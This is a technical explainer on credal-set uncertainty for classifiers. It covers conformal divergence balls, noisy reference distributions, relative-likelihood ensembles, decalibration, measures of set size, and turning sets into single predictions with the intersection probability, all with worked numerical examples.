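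The five scores produced sets of different sizes and shapes. Javanmardi and colleagues warn that the inner-product score can exclude the base prediction from its own set or leave the set empty. For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), p itself scores 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, while certainty about cat, (1, 0, 0), scores only 0.30. A threshold of 0.4 would therefore admit (1, 0, 0) and exclude p, and a threshold below 0.3 would leave the set empty. Caprio and colleagues also use a weighted sum of class scores, which cuts the simplex along a straight line, so the resulting set is convex but is not a ball around p.

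Reference distributions are needed only for calibration. In another experiment, Javanmardi and colleagues used an image classifier trained on the single labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They calibrated it on CIFAR-10H, which adds distributions of human labels for the test photographs. For one photograph, the classifier strongly favoured cat over dog, while the human votes were split almost evenly.

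Datasets of this kind are still uncommon. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), who present *probly*, a software library for uncertainty methods, say that existing benchmarks had not yet systematically tested such methods on data whose targets are distributions.

### When the references are noisy

A hundred votes only approximate the distribution that a much larger population would give. If 70% of that population would say "cat", the share among a hundred voters from it will be between 0.65 and 0.75 about two-thirds of the time. Calibrating on vote shares guarantees coverage only of vote shares, which may differ from the population's distribution. Caprio and colleagues add that the guarantee depends on how the annotations become a distribution, and assumes that the same annotators would label the calibration examples and the new input.

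Javanmardi and colleagues prove a coverage guarantee for the true distribution. They assume that, for every input, replacing the true distribution with the noisy one changes the score by less than a tolerance η with probability at least 1 − δ. They calibrate on the noisy references with the stricter miscoverage rate (ε − δ)/(1 − δ), then add η to the radius. The enlarged ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − ε.

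The proof multiplies two probabilities. The noisy reference lies inside the original ball with a probability of at least 1 − (ε − δ)/(1 − δ) = (1 − ε)/(1 − δ). When it does, the true distribution lies inside the enlarged ball unless the noise changed the score by η or more, which has a probability of at most δ. The enlarged ball therefore contains the true distribution with a probability of at least (1 − ε)/(1 − δ) × (1 − δ) = 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, the stricter rate (ε − δ)/(1 − δ) is 0.082, and with 500 examples γ becomes the 461st smallest score plus η, instead of the 451st smallest score.

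Choosing η and δ is the hard part, and Javanmardi and colleagues call it an open problem in general. Total variation is the simplest case, because by the triangle inequality the score cannot change by more than the distance between the noisy and the true distribution. For a hundred independent votes, three classes and δ = 0.02, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives η ≈ 0.17, which is a large addition to a distance that cannot exceed 1.

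With KL(r‖p), a single vote can change the score a lot. Suppose the base model gives a class a probability of one in a million, and none of the hundred voters picks it. The score is almost 0. If one voter picks that class by accident, the score rises to 0.082, which is most of the radius in the running example.

KL(p‖r) has a worse problem, because it is infinite whenever a class gets no votes but has positive probability under the base model. If that happens for 50 of 500 calibration examples, the 451st score is infinite and the set is the whole simplex. Using this version of the ball therefore requires smoothing the votes first, for instance by adding a fraction of a vote to every class.

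In practice, noise often makes the set larger than necessary, which helps maintain coverage. Javanmardi and colleagues tested this on 1,500 artificial inputs with known true distributions and 3 to 10 classes, drawing 1, 5, 10 or 100 votes for each. Without correction for noise, the total-variation ball contained the true distribution at about the target rate of 90% or more in almost all settings, even with one vote per input. The radius shrank as the number of votes grew.

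Using a single vote as the reference can make the radius very large even when the base model is perfect. If every input has the true distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) over cat, fox and dog, and the model predicts exactly that, a radius of 0 is enough. But a single vote puts all the reference probability on one class, at a total-variation distance from p of 0.3 if the vote is for cat, 0.8 for fox and 0.9 for dog. With a target of 90%, the radius is then 0.8 or 0.9, and the set covers most of the simplex. Ordinary labels are single votes, so they are a poor substitute for reference distributions.

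The simulated votes were independent draws from the truth, but real annotators may make the same mistake as the model, for example when poor lighting makes a fox look like a cat to both. The scores are then small even though the truth is far from the model's prediction, so noisy calibration gives a radius that is too small.

### A large model as the reference

Huang and colleagues use no human votes. Before deployment of their phone-and-data-centre system, the large model labels a collection of unlabelled inputs with its own output distributions. The designers then compute the divergence of each distribution from the small model's output and choose γ by the recipe above. At run time, the phone needs only the small model and the single number γ.

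Unlabelled inputs are easy to obtain, so the calibration set can be large. The references have no sampling noise because the target is the large model's own output. The softmax function also gives every class a positive probability.

One test of the guarantee used photographs of airplanes, cars and birds. The large model was right 95.6% of the time. The small models were trained for different lengths of time, and their accuracies ranged from 70% to 90%. With the KL ball and a 90% coverage target, coverage stayed close to 90% for all the small models, and the sets became smaller as the small model improved. The same pattern held for sentence pairs, where the small model's quality was varied by storing its weights at lower precision.

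This guarantee concerns the large model's output, which may be wrong. In the sentence-pair experiment, the large model mislabelled about 8% of the inputs. Suppose a photograph shows a fox in poor light, and human voters would give (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The small model outputs p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the large one (0.85, 0.10, 0.05). The KL divergence of the large model's output from p is 0.061, so a ball with γ = 0.1 contains it, and this input counts as a success. The voters' distribution is far outside the ball, at a divergence of 0.91. Models that learned from similar data are likely to share some mistakes, and the recipe cannot detect these because it measures only the difference between the two models.

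The 90% coverage is also not guaranteed for inputs that the phone selects by looking at the set. For example, if the phone acts only when its set is small, coverage among the inputs it acts on could be well below 90%, because confident mistakes also get small sets. Guaranteeing a rate for those inputs would require calibrating separately on inputs of that kind.

Coverage also does not ensure that a single distribution taken from the set is well calibrated. In experiments, Huang and colleagues found that such a distribution often had a lower ECE than the small model's output, but this does not follow from their theorem.

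Huang's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, which includes this work, acknowledges that a small model cannot make reliable decisions on every input, no matter what set is built around its output. The thesis therefore extends the system so that the small model handles only the inputs on which its decision should agree with the large model's. The rest go to the large model, which must be kept available.

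### One radius for every input

All the balls above have the same radius, so the blurry cat and the unfamiliar breed still get identical sets. Javanmardi and colleagues consider this a weakness of calibrating a distance from one predicted distribution.

Their alternative is to train the network to output a Dirichlet distribution, a common second-order distribution over the simplex. A candidate's score is 1 minus the ratio of its density to the highest density anywhere on the simplex. The set contains every candidate whose ratio is at least a threshold set by calibration, so it is smaller when the predicted distribution is more sharply peaked.

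The table shows how much of the simplex each set covered for three sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, with a miscoverage rate of 20%. The total-variation and KL sets vary little in size between pairs, while the largest second-order set is about eight times the size of the smallest.

| Second sentence of the pair | Total variation | KL(r‖p) | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman is drinking water | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
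| People are screaming | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| A shot snaps at a boarder of snow | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The researchers acknowledge that second-order networks are harder to train. As a remedy for ordinary networks, they describe a normalised score, which divides each distance by an estimate of how difficult the input is. The calibrated threshold then gives hard inputs a larger radius than easy ones. The ranking argument works for any score fixed before calibration, so the average guarantee still holds under both changes, but neither extends it to each individual input.

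### A radius from nearby training data

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, set a separate radius for each input based on the amount of similar training data. Their method needs only a trained network and its ordinary training labels.

Before its last layer computes the class scores, a network turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar inputs tend to have similar embeddings. The method stores the embeddings of the training examples. For a new input x, it finds the 200 nearest ones and gives each a weight between 0 and 1, with closer examples getting higher weights. The evidence eₖ(x) for class k is the sum of the weights of the examples with that label, and e(x) is the total over all classes. The ball is centred on the neighbours' weighted vote, p̂ₖ = eₖ(x)/e(x), instead of the softmax output p.

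The next step treats the evidence as if it were a count of observed labels. With e = 10 and p̂ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), this amounts to seven cats, two foxes and one dog. The local relative likelihood of a candidate q is the probability of those labels under q, divided by their probability under p̂:

Λ(q) = Π (qₖ/p̂ₖ)^eₖ

The relative likelihood Λ(q) equals 1 for q = p̂ and is lower for every other candidate. For q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), it is (0.5/0.7)⁷ × (0.3/0.2)² × (0.2/0.1) = 0.43, so the labels are 43% as probable under q as under p̂. The credal set keeps every q with Λ(q) ≥ c, where c is a threshold between 0 and 1.

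Taking logarithms shows that this set is a divergence ball. Since eₖ = e p̂ₖ,

ln Λ(q) = Σ eₖ ln(qₖ/p̂ₖ) = −e Σ p̂ₖ ln(p̂ₖ/qₖ) = −e KL(p̂‖q)

The condition Λ(q) ≥ c is therefore the same as

KL(p̂‖q) ≤ ln(1/c)/e(x)

The radius is inversely proportional to the evidence e. With c = 0.5, ln(1/c) is 0.693, so the radius is about 0.069 for e = 10 and 0.0069 for e = 100. The table gives the resulting intervals for p̂ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Its last column gives the highest probability that the ball allows for a class with no nearby examples, 1 − c^(1/e).

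| Evidence e | Radius | Cat | Class with no nearby examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.168–0.987 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.517–0.848 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 0.644–0.752 | 0.0069 |

This can distinguish the two photographs that a global radius treats alike. If the training data contain many blurry pictures like the first one, its evidence is high and its set is small. The unfamiliar breed has few close neighbours, so its set is large even if their weighted vote is the same as for the first photograph. The naive credal classifier's intervals narrow with more data for the same reason.

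The last column matters most when the rare outcome is dangerous. Löhr and colleagues simulate a car that plans a route past hazardous spots after seeing only a few earlier drives through them. If nobody has crashed at a spot, the best single estimate of the crash probability is 0. With c = 0.15, the upper probability of a crash is 0.85 after one drive without a crash, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. The true probability was 0.1, so the interval narrowly missed it after twenty drives.

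The evidence e is a sum of weights whose size depends on how quickly similarity falls with distance, which the designer chooses. Doubling every weight would halve the radius without any change in the data. The threshold c is not a coverage level. If the nearby labels were numerous independent draws from the reference distribution, a theorem by the statistician Samuel Wilks would put the ball's coverage for three classes at about 1 − c. That is 50% for c = 0.5 and only 5% for c = 0.95, a value that several of the experiments use. Real neighbours are different inputs with their own label distributions, so even this figure is only a guide. The final set is somewhat larger than the ball, because the method replaces the ball with the box that its class intervals define.

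They tested coverage on CIFAR-10H and report a good balance of high coverage and small sets compared with other credal methods. They leave open whether a formal guarantee like the conformal one is possible. The method also depends on the embeddings. If the network places the unfamiliar breed among familiar cats, e is large and the set is small when it should be large.

Conformal calibration could supply a guarantee if reference distributions r were available. Each calibration example would get the score e(x) × KL(p̂‖r), and T would be the usual conformal quantile of these scores. The radius for a new input would be T/e(x), so T would replace ln(1/c). The ranking argument holds as long as the embeddings and weights are fixed before calibration. Reference distributions built from human votes would need smoothing, because the divergence is infinite if r is zero for a class to which p̂ gives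 positive probability. The guarantee would again hold on average over inputs, but the sets would be wider where training data are scarce.

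## How large can a set be before it stops being informative?

A classifier that returns the whole simplex for every input has perfect coverage, because the simplex contains every possible reference distribution, but as Huang and colleagues point out, this answer is uninformative. A single distribution gives an exact probability for each class, but it almost never equals the reference distribution, so its coverage is close to zero. Useful sets lie between these two extremes, and comparing them requires a measure of size.

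### Four measures of size

Huang and colleagues measure set size as the average share of the simplex's volume that a set takes up. With three classes, the KL ball around p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) with γ = 0.1 takes up about 14% of the triangle's area. Javanmardi and colleagues estimated this share by counting how many of about 20,000 distributions on a grid over the triangle fell inside the set. They found that this took too much computation for more than three classes, so they reported the calibrated threshold instead. The threshold shows whether sets of one kind grow or shrink, but it can't be used to compare different kinds, because a radius of 0.1 doesn't correspond to the same set size under KL and total variation.

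*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2025) measures a set's size by the mean width of its class intervals. For the same ball, the widths are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.26, so the mean is 0.34. The paper reports 1 minus this mean and calls it "efficiency", so a higher value means a smaller set.

A third measure is the entropy gap, the difference between the highest and lowest Shannon entropy in the set. For the ball, it is 1.04 − 0.42 = 0.62. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* proposes a fourth, half the largest distance between any two members of the set. If the distance is total variation, the largest distance equals the width of the widest interval that the set gives to any event. For the ball, "cat" has the widest interval, so the largest distance is 0.40.

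| Credal set | Share of simplex | Mean width | Entropy gap | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The point p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triangle from three networks | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| KL ball, γ = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Whole simplex | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 |

All four measures rank these sets in the same order, but each one can mislead.

Volume is a misleading measure of a set's size when there are many classes. In the ε-contamination set with ε = 0.5, every class has an interval of width 0.5. This set is a half-scale copy of the simplex, so its share of the simplex's volume is 0.5^(K−1) for K classes. That is 25% for three classes, 0.2% for ten and less than 10^(−300) for a thousand, although each class probability is equally uncertain in all three cases. A set can even have no volume and still give very little information. If all members give dog a probability of 0,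 but cat and fox can have any probabilities that add up to 1, the set is a line and has no area. Löhr and colleagues reject volume because it is hard to compute and unintuitive in high dimensions.

The mean width has a similar weakness. If two of a thousand classes, cat and fox, share all the probability in unknown proportions, the mean width is only 2/1,000 = 0.002. Mean widths are therefore not comparable between tasks with different numbers of classes. The largest distance between members is 1 here, which reflects the uncertainty about cat and fox, but it does not account for the narrower intervals.

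The mean width also does not measure a set's shape. Löhr and colleagues trained ordinary ensembles of 20 networks on CIFAR-10 and built two kinds of set from their outputs. Both had a mean width of 0.037, but the box defined by the class intervals contained the human label distribution for 45% of the test photographs, while the smallest convex set around the outputs contained it for none. With ten classes the simplex has nine dimensions, and a convex set around 20 points fills very little of it.

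The entropy gap can give a fairly informative set the same score as complete ignorance. Suppose there are two classes and the set contains every distribution that gives cat a probability of at least 0.5. The entropy is 0 when cat has probability 1 and ln 2 when it has probability 0.5, so the gap is ln 2, the same as for the whole simplex. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* objects that the gap is only the remainder of a subtraction and lacks an axiomatic justification. The gap is also slow to compute. Löhr and colleagues needed up to 0.07 seconds per input for ten classes, and estimated about 70 hours for all their experiments with it.

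### When a set no longer answers a question

No single size marks the point at which a set becomes uninformative, because that depends on the question and on where the set lies. Suppose the question is which class is most likely. A KL ball answers it as long as it contains no distribution in which the top class ties with another. The closest such distribution to p makes the two most likely classes equal and keeps the other classes in proportion. If their base probabilities are p₁ and p₂, its divergence from p is

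−ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)

Once γ reaches this value, the ball no longer determines the label. The table gives the value for three base predictions, with the mean interval width of the ball at that radius.

| Base prediction | Radius at which the top two classes tie | Mean width of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.57 | 0.52 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.164 | 0.42 |
| (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) | 0.0017 | 0.05 |

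A ball with a mean width of 0.5 can thus still determine the class, while a ball a tenth as wide may not. How wide a ball can be and still be informative also depends on the question. With γ = 0.1, the ball in the running example still shows that cat is the most likely class. But its interval for cat is 0.485 to 0.887, so it does not show whether cat is more likely than all the other classes combined.

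### The coverage–size curve

Higher coverage generally requires larger sets, so Löhr and colleagues judge a method by both coverage and size. Many methods have a setting that controls the size of the sets, such as the miscoverage rate ε in conformal calibration. Each value of the setting gives a coverage and a mean width, and plotting these pairs gives a curve that runs from sets containing a single point to the whole simplex.

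One method dominates another if its coverage is at least as high, its sets are at least as small, and it is strictly better on at least one of the two. If one method has higher coverage but larger sets, neither dominates, and the choice depends on the user. If one method's curve lies above another's, it has higher coverage at every set size and is better for any user who accepts these two criteria. The earlier sense of "dominates" applies to classes, not methods.

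The curve is reliable only to the extent that the reference distributions and the measure of size are. Coverage also counts a set that barely excludes the reference distribution as a failure, just like a set at the opposite corner of the simplex.

### Ensembles of plausible networks

Networks trained in the usual way from different random starts tend to end up near the same solution, so an ordinary ensemble gives small sets. Löhr and colleagues build larger sets by including networks that fit the training data less well. They define a network's relative likelihood as the probability it gives the training labels, divided by the probability the best-fitting network gives them. A network is plausible if its relative likelihood is at least c. The credal set for an input contains the outputs of all plausible networks, and lowering c makes it larger.

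They illustrate the trade-off with a fair coin that lands heads six times in ten tosses, so the best-fitting probability of heads is 0.6. With c = 0.9, the plausible probabilities run from 0.53 to 0.67 and exclude the true value of 0.5. With c = 0.5, they run from 0.41 to 0.77 and include it.

Nobody can list all the plausible versions of a neural network, so Löhr and colleagues train a finite number of them. They first train one network in the usual way to stand for the best fit. They train the other members from new starting points and stop each one as soon as its relative likelihood reaches a target. The targets are spread evenly between c and 1, so for c = 0.8 and 20 members they are roughly 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and so on.

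Early stopping alone does not make the members differ enough, because networks usually begin training with outputs near the uniform distribution. The set then starts as a small region in the middle of the simplex, as if it represented precise knowledge. Löhr and colleagues instead add 100 to one class score in the last layer of each network before training, with a different class for successive members. Each network initially gives its class a probability near 1, and together the networks span the whole simplex. The set therefore represents complete ignorance at first and shrinks as the networks learn. In tests on ChaosNLI, adding small constants gave low coverage. Adding 200 or 500 gave large sets even at high values of c, possibly because some networks failed to converge.

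The table shows part of their results for two datasets, with human label distributions as the reference.

| Method | ChaosNLI coverage | ChaosNLI mean width | CIFAR-10 coverage | CIFAR-10 mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood, c = 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Relative likelihood, c = 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Relative likelihood, c = 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
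| Relative likelihood, c = 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary ensemble, box | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Bayesian networks with several priors | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The relative-likelihood ensemble with c = 1 dominates the Bayesian networks on both datasets, though Löhr and colleagues had to rebuild the Bayesian method from a general description because its code was not public. No relative-likelihood ensemble in the table dominates the ordinary ensemble or is dominated by it. The main advantage of the new method is that varying c gives a range of results, some with much higher coverage than the ordinary ensemble's single point on the plot.

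High coverage requires wide sets on ChaosNLI. Even at a mean width of 0.69, the sets miss the reference distribution for 15% of the sentence pairs. The same c gives different coverage on different data, such as 41% and 58% for c = 0.8, so choosing c does not guarantee a coverage level as a conformal method does.

The reported accuracies also cast doubt on whether c was applied as defined. At c = 0.2, the least accurate CIFAR-10 member was right on only 49% of the test photographs, against 93.5% for the best-fitting network. Under the definition, c = 0.2 allows a total loss of ln 5 ≈ 1.6 in log-likelihood over all 50,000 training photographs, which is far too little to halve a network's accuracy. A loss of 1.6 per photograph fits the accuracies much better, so the thresholds seem to apply to the average likelihood per example, which admits networks that the definition would rule out. If so,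 c is still useful for controlling the size of the set, but it no longer measures how strongly the data as a whole count against a network.

Löhr and colleagues varied the number of networks from 1 to 50 on ChaosNLI to see how many the method needs. One network gave a coverage of 0, and two or three could not span the simplex even with c = 0. The curve stopped changing noticeably at about 20 networks. ChaosNLI has only three classes, and a task with more classes would probably need more networks. At c = 0, each network is almost certain of one class, so covering the simplex for a hundred classes takes at least a hundred networks.

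### Decalibration

Training 20 networks is infeasible for the largest models. Hofman and colleagues still use relative likelihood, but apply it to a single trained network. They call the method decalibration because it deliberately moves the probabilities away from the best fit.

For each class, the method adds a constant t to that class's score on every training example and recomputes the probability of the training labels. The fit worsens as t moves away from its best value in either direction. The method finds the lowest and highest t for which the relative likelihood is at least c. For a new input, it adds each of these two constants to the class's score and applies softmax, which gives the lower and upper probability of the class. Adding t multiplies the class's odds, pₖ/(1 − pₖ), by e^t.

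Suppose the training data are 100 photographs, the network outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for all of them, and 70 show cats. With c = 0.5, the cat score can fall by about 0.25 or rise by 0.26, which turns a cat probability of 0.7 into the interval 0.644 to 0.752. For other inputs, the same shifts turn 0.5 into 0.44 to 0.57, and 0.98 into 0.974 to 0.985. With 10,000 such photographs, the interval around 0.7 would narrow to 0.695 to 0.705.

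The calculation takes little compute because it involves only two small optimisation problems per class, each with one unknown and a single solution, and the resulting constants work for every later input. In a test on CIFAR-10, training the single network took 36 minutes. Training took 5.9 hours for an ordinary ten-member ensemble and 3.5 hours for a relative-likelihood ensemble, which was faster because of early stopping. Prediction took 1.5 seconds with decalibration and about 11.5 seconds with either ensemble.

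On CIFAR-10, decalibration dominated the relative-likelihood ensemble at high coverage and performed similarly at medium coverage. On ChaosNLI, decalibration matched the relative-likelihood ensemble at high coverage and an ordinary ensemble at low coverage, so it spanned nearly the whole curve on its own.

Hofman and colleagues also applied the method to pretrained models that they could not retrain, including CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes. The original training data were unavailable, so they measured likelihood on CIFAR-10's training photographs. CLIP misclassified a photograph of a ship out of the water in a dock, but the intervals were appropriately wide for ship, truck and automobile. The medical model BiomedCLIP misclassified a melanoma, a skin cancer, with high confidence and narrow intervals. Ordinary CLIP classified it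 correctly with wider intervals, although it was less accurate than BiomedCLIP on that dataset overall.

The melanoma example shows a limit of decalibration. Its constants are the same for every input, so the intervals depend on the input only through the network's output. The blurry cat and the unfamiliar breed would again get the same set. This may explain why decalibration is worse than the two ensembles at detecting inputs unlike the training data. With c = 0.95, it scored 0.885 at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, where chance is 0.5. The relative-likelihood ensemble scored 0.917 and an ordinary ensemble 0.957, both with 20 members.

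Larger sets made detection worse for both methods. At c = 0.4, the relative-likelihood ensemble scored 0.739 and decalibration scored 0.303, meaning that decalibration usually assigned more uncertainty to the familiar photographs than to the unfamiliar ones. The c that gives the best coverage can therefore make the set's size useless for detecting unfamiliar photographs.

The intervals may also be too narrow for the stated c. Hofman and colleagues shift one score at a time, but shifting several together could move a probability further for the same c. The upper probabilities would still be easy to compute, but finding the lower ones can require searching among many local solutions. Even then, the intervals would cover only shifted copies of one network and leave out equally plausible networks that learned something different.

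### What makes a ball smaller

A better base model gives smaller balls at the same coverage. In the image test by Huang and colleagues, the ball's share of the simplex fell as the small model's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%.

An approximation shows where the reduction comes from. For small γ and three classes, the KL ball is nearly an ellipse, and its share of the simplex is about

4πγ √(p₁p₂p₃)

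For the running example, this gives 0.149, close to the actual 0.139. A better model usually diverges less from the reference, so calibration gives a smaller γ. The model also tends to be more confident, which makes the product p₁p₂p₃ smaller. Halving γ roughly halves the area but reduces the interval widths by only about 30%, because the widths grow with the square root of γ. The same improvement can therefore look larger when measured by area than by interval width.

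The size of the set also depends on the choice of divergence. Javanmardi and colleagues note that a score suited to the problem tends to give smaller sets at the same coverage. The total-variation ball covers the same fraction of the simplex, 6γ², wherever it fits inside the triangle, while the KL ball shrinks as the base prediction approaches a corner. KL therefore has an advantage when the model's confident predictions are usually close to the reference, but total variation could have the advantage when the model is often confidently wrong.

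### Scores that combine accuracy and size

A single number allows a ranking of all methods, even those that do not dominate each other. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, propose

score = distance to the truth + λ × non-specificity

Lower scores are better. The distance is the KL divergence from the true label to the closest member of the set. Since the label puts all its probability on one class, this equals −ln of the upper probability of that class. Non-specificity measures how much probability the set leaves unassigned. It divides a total of 1 among single classes and groups of classes, multiplies each group's portion by the logarithm of the group's size, and sums the results.

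Every distribution in the triangle from three networks gives cat at least 0.60, fox at least 0.10 and dog at least 0.05, so these amounts go to the single classes. "Cat or fox" has a lower probability of 0.80, which is 0.10 more than the lower probabilities of cat and fox combined, so 0.10 goes to that pair. The remaining 0.15 goes to all three classes together. Non-specificity is 0.10 ln 2 + 0.15 ln 3 = 0.23. It is 0 for a single distribution and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for the whole simplex.

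The best-scoring set depends on the weight λ. If the photograph shows a cat, the distance is 0.36 for the point p, 0.16 for the triangle and 0 for the whole simplex. The simplex has the best score when λ is below 0.19, the triangle when λ is between 0.19 and 0.83, and the point when λ is above 0.83. If the photograph shows a fox, the triangle scores better than the point for any λ below 2.4, because the point's error is larger than it is for a cat.

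With a low λ, the score can therefore rank a completely uninformative prediction first, while a high λ penalises any imprecision. Manchingal and colleagues leave λ to the user, who has to decide how much accuracy to give up for more precision. The score also takes much more computation when there are many classes, because each added class doubles the number of groups, so they restrict it to a fixed number of the most relevant groups.

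The same kind of judgement arises for classifiers that return a set of classes, such as "cat or fox". *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2012) derives a score for such answers from a list of assumptions. One part of the score is objective, and the other depends on how averse the decision-maker is to variable results.

Suppose one classifier always answers "cat or fox" and the truth is always one of the two, while another picks one of them by tossing a fair coin. If a correct answer with two classes earns half a point, both average half a point per photograph, but the first earns it every time and the second earns either one point or nothing. A risk-averse person should prefer the first classifier's steady results, and so should give its answers more than half a point. How much more is a matter of preference and can't be determined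 from the test data.

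## How do averaging and other central points turn a set into one prediction?

The obvious way to turn a credal set into one distribution is to take its middle. The middle can be defined in more than one way, and the choice can change the model's confidence.

### Three kinds of average

In the cat example, the outputs of three networks form a triangle of plausible distributions. "The average" of this triangle could mean any of the following:

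- the plain mean, which averages the networks' outputs
- the uniform mean, which averages all the distributions in the set and gives equal areas equal weight
- the corner mean, which averages the set's extreme points

For this triangle, the plain mean, the uniform mean and the corner mean are all (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). If a fourth network repeats the first network's output, (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), the triangle doesn't change, so the uniform mean and the corner mean stay the same. The plain mean counts that output twice, so its probability for cat rises to 0.738.

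If the fourth network's output is (0.85, 0.09, 0.06) instead, it lies just outside the triangle. The set gains a fourth corner but only about 5% more area. The probability of cat is now 0.738 under the corner mean and 0.704 under the uniform mean. The corner mean can therefore change a lot when the set has hardly changed.

A divergence ball comes from a single network, so it has no list of outputs to average. It also has infinitely many extreme points, and Montes, in *Coalitional game theory VS Imprecise probabilities*, leaves open how to average the extreme points of such a set. The uniform mean can still be approximated by averaging the grid points that fall inside the ball. For the KL ball around p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) with γ = 0.1, it is about (0.671, 0.210, 0.119).

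### Equal weight on which scale?

With two classes, a credal set is an interval for the probability of one class, and its uniform mean is the interval's midpoint. If the base model gives the top class probability 0.9 and γ is 0.1, the KL ball runs from 0.743 to 0.999, so the midpoint is 0.871. This is below 0.9 because the ball extends 0.157 toward the uniform distribution but only 0.099 toward probability 1.

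A network computes scores before it computes probabilities, so spreading the weight evenly over the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), would be just as natural. On that scale, the same interval runs from 1.06 to 6.98, and more than two-thirds of it corresponds to probabilities above 0.95. The average probability is then 0.950. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.982.

The same set therefore gives a confidence of 0.871, 0.950 or 0.982, compared with the base model's 0.9. The same problem arises with the cube, where a uniform distribution over the side length is not uniform over the volume. Log-odds are also infinite at 0 and 1, so averaging them fails whenever the set touches the edge of the simplex.

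### The intersection probability

The intersection probability avoids weighting the members of the set. It uses only the lower end lₖ and the upper end uₖ of each class's interval:

qₖ = lₖ + β(uₖ − lₖ)

The fraction β is the same for every class. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, it can only be

β = (1 − Σ lₖ) / Σ (uₖ − lₖ)

In the running example, the intervals are [0.485, 0.887] for cat, [0.046, 0.395] for fox and [0.001, 0.257] for dog. The lower ends add up to about 0.53 and the widths to about 1.01, so β is about 0.464. The resulting prediction is about (0.672, 0.208, 0.120), almost the same as the uniform mean. Equivalently, each class gets its lower probability, and the remaining 0.47 is divided among the classes in proportion to the widths of their intervals.

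Cuzzolin (2022), in *The intersection probability*, argues that the intersection probability is the natural way to turn class intervals into one distribution. The intervals are all constraints of the same kind and give no reason to treat one class differently from another. The distribution should therefore sit at the same relative position in every interval, and only one distribution does.

Two simpler rules fail in the running example. The midpoints of the intervals add up to 1.036, so they are not a distribution. Dividing the lower ends by their sum gives a distribution, but it assigns cat a probability of 0.911, which is above the top of cat's interval. The intersection probability always stays inside every interval.

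For a divergence ball, the rule never changes the predicted class, because both ends of a class's interval rise with its base probability. The rule also takes little computation, since it needs only the two ends for each class. Huang and colleagues use it to get the phone's final prediction from the ball.

With two classes, the two intervals have the same width, so β is ½ and the intersection probability is the midpoint, which is also the uniform mean. For the base prediction of 0.9, both methods give 0.871.

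### What happens with many classes

Treating all classes equally makes the result depend on how finely the designer divides them. Suppose again that the top class has a base probability of 0.9 and γ is 0.1. The table shows the intersection probability of the top class when the other classes share the remaining 0.1 equally.

| Number of other classes | Total width of their intervals | β | Top class |
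|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.871 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.808 |
| 1,000 | 22.6 | 0.011 | 0.746 |

The top class has the interval 0.743 to 0.999 in every row. But each of the thousand small classes could rise from 0.0001 to about 0.023, and the widths of their intervals add up even though the classes could not all rise that far at once. The large total width makes β tiny, so the top class's probability ends up close to the lower end of its interval. Splitting "not a cat" into a thousand finer labels would lower the probability of "cat" from 0.871 to 0.746 with no new evidence about the photograph.

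The same effect can push the intersection probability out of the ball. Cuzzolin notes that the intersection probability always satisfies the class intervals but need not belong to the credal set they came from. Suppose the base model p gives cat 0.7, fox 0.2, dog 0.099 and each of a thousand other classes one in a million. With a radius of γ = 0.1, any one of these thousand classes can rise to 0.012. The intersection probability then gives cat about 0.50 and the thousand classes a total of 0.43, compared with 0.001 in the base model. Its KL divergence from p is about 2.35, more than twenty times the radius.

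Huang and colleagues tested the rule with three classes, where this problem is small. For larger tasks, a simple safeguard would be to compute the result's divergence from p and, if it exceeds γ, move the result straight toward p until it is back in the ball.

### The credal wrapper

Class intervals can also come from several networks. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, start with an ordinary ensemble or with several outputs sampled from a Bayesian network. Their method needs no further training:

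1. For each class, take the lowest and the highest probability in the outputs.
2. Keep every distribution that respects all these intervals. This box is never empty, because it contains each of the outputs.
3. Compute the intersection probability and predict its most likely class.

For example, suppose three weather forecasts conflict. The first, second and third put the probability of rain at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, that of sun at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and that of cloud at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2. The intervals are [0.1, 0.7] for rain, [0.1, 0.6] for sun and [0.2, 0.7] for cloud. The lower ends add up to 0.4, leaving 0.6 to distribute over a total width of 1.6. The intersection probability therefore adds the fraction β = 0.6/1.6 = 0.375 of each interval's width to its lower end, which gives (0.325, 0.2875, 0.3875) for rain, sun and cloud. The plain mean is (0.333, 0.300, 0.367). Both predict cloud, with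 slightly more confidence under the intersection probability.

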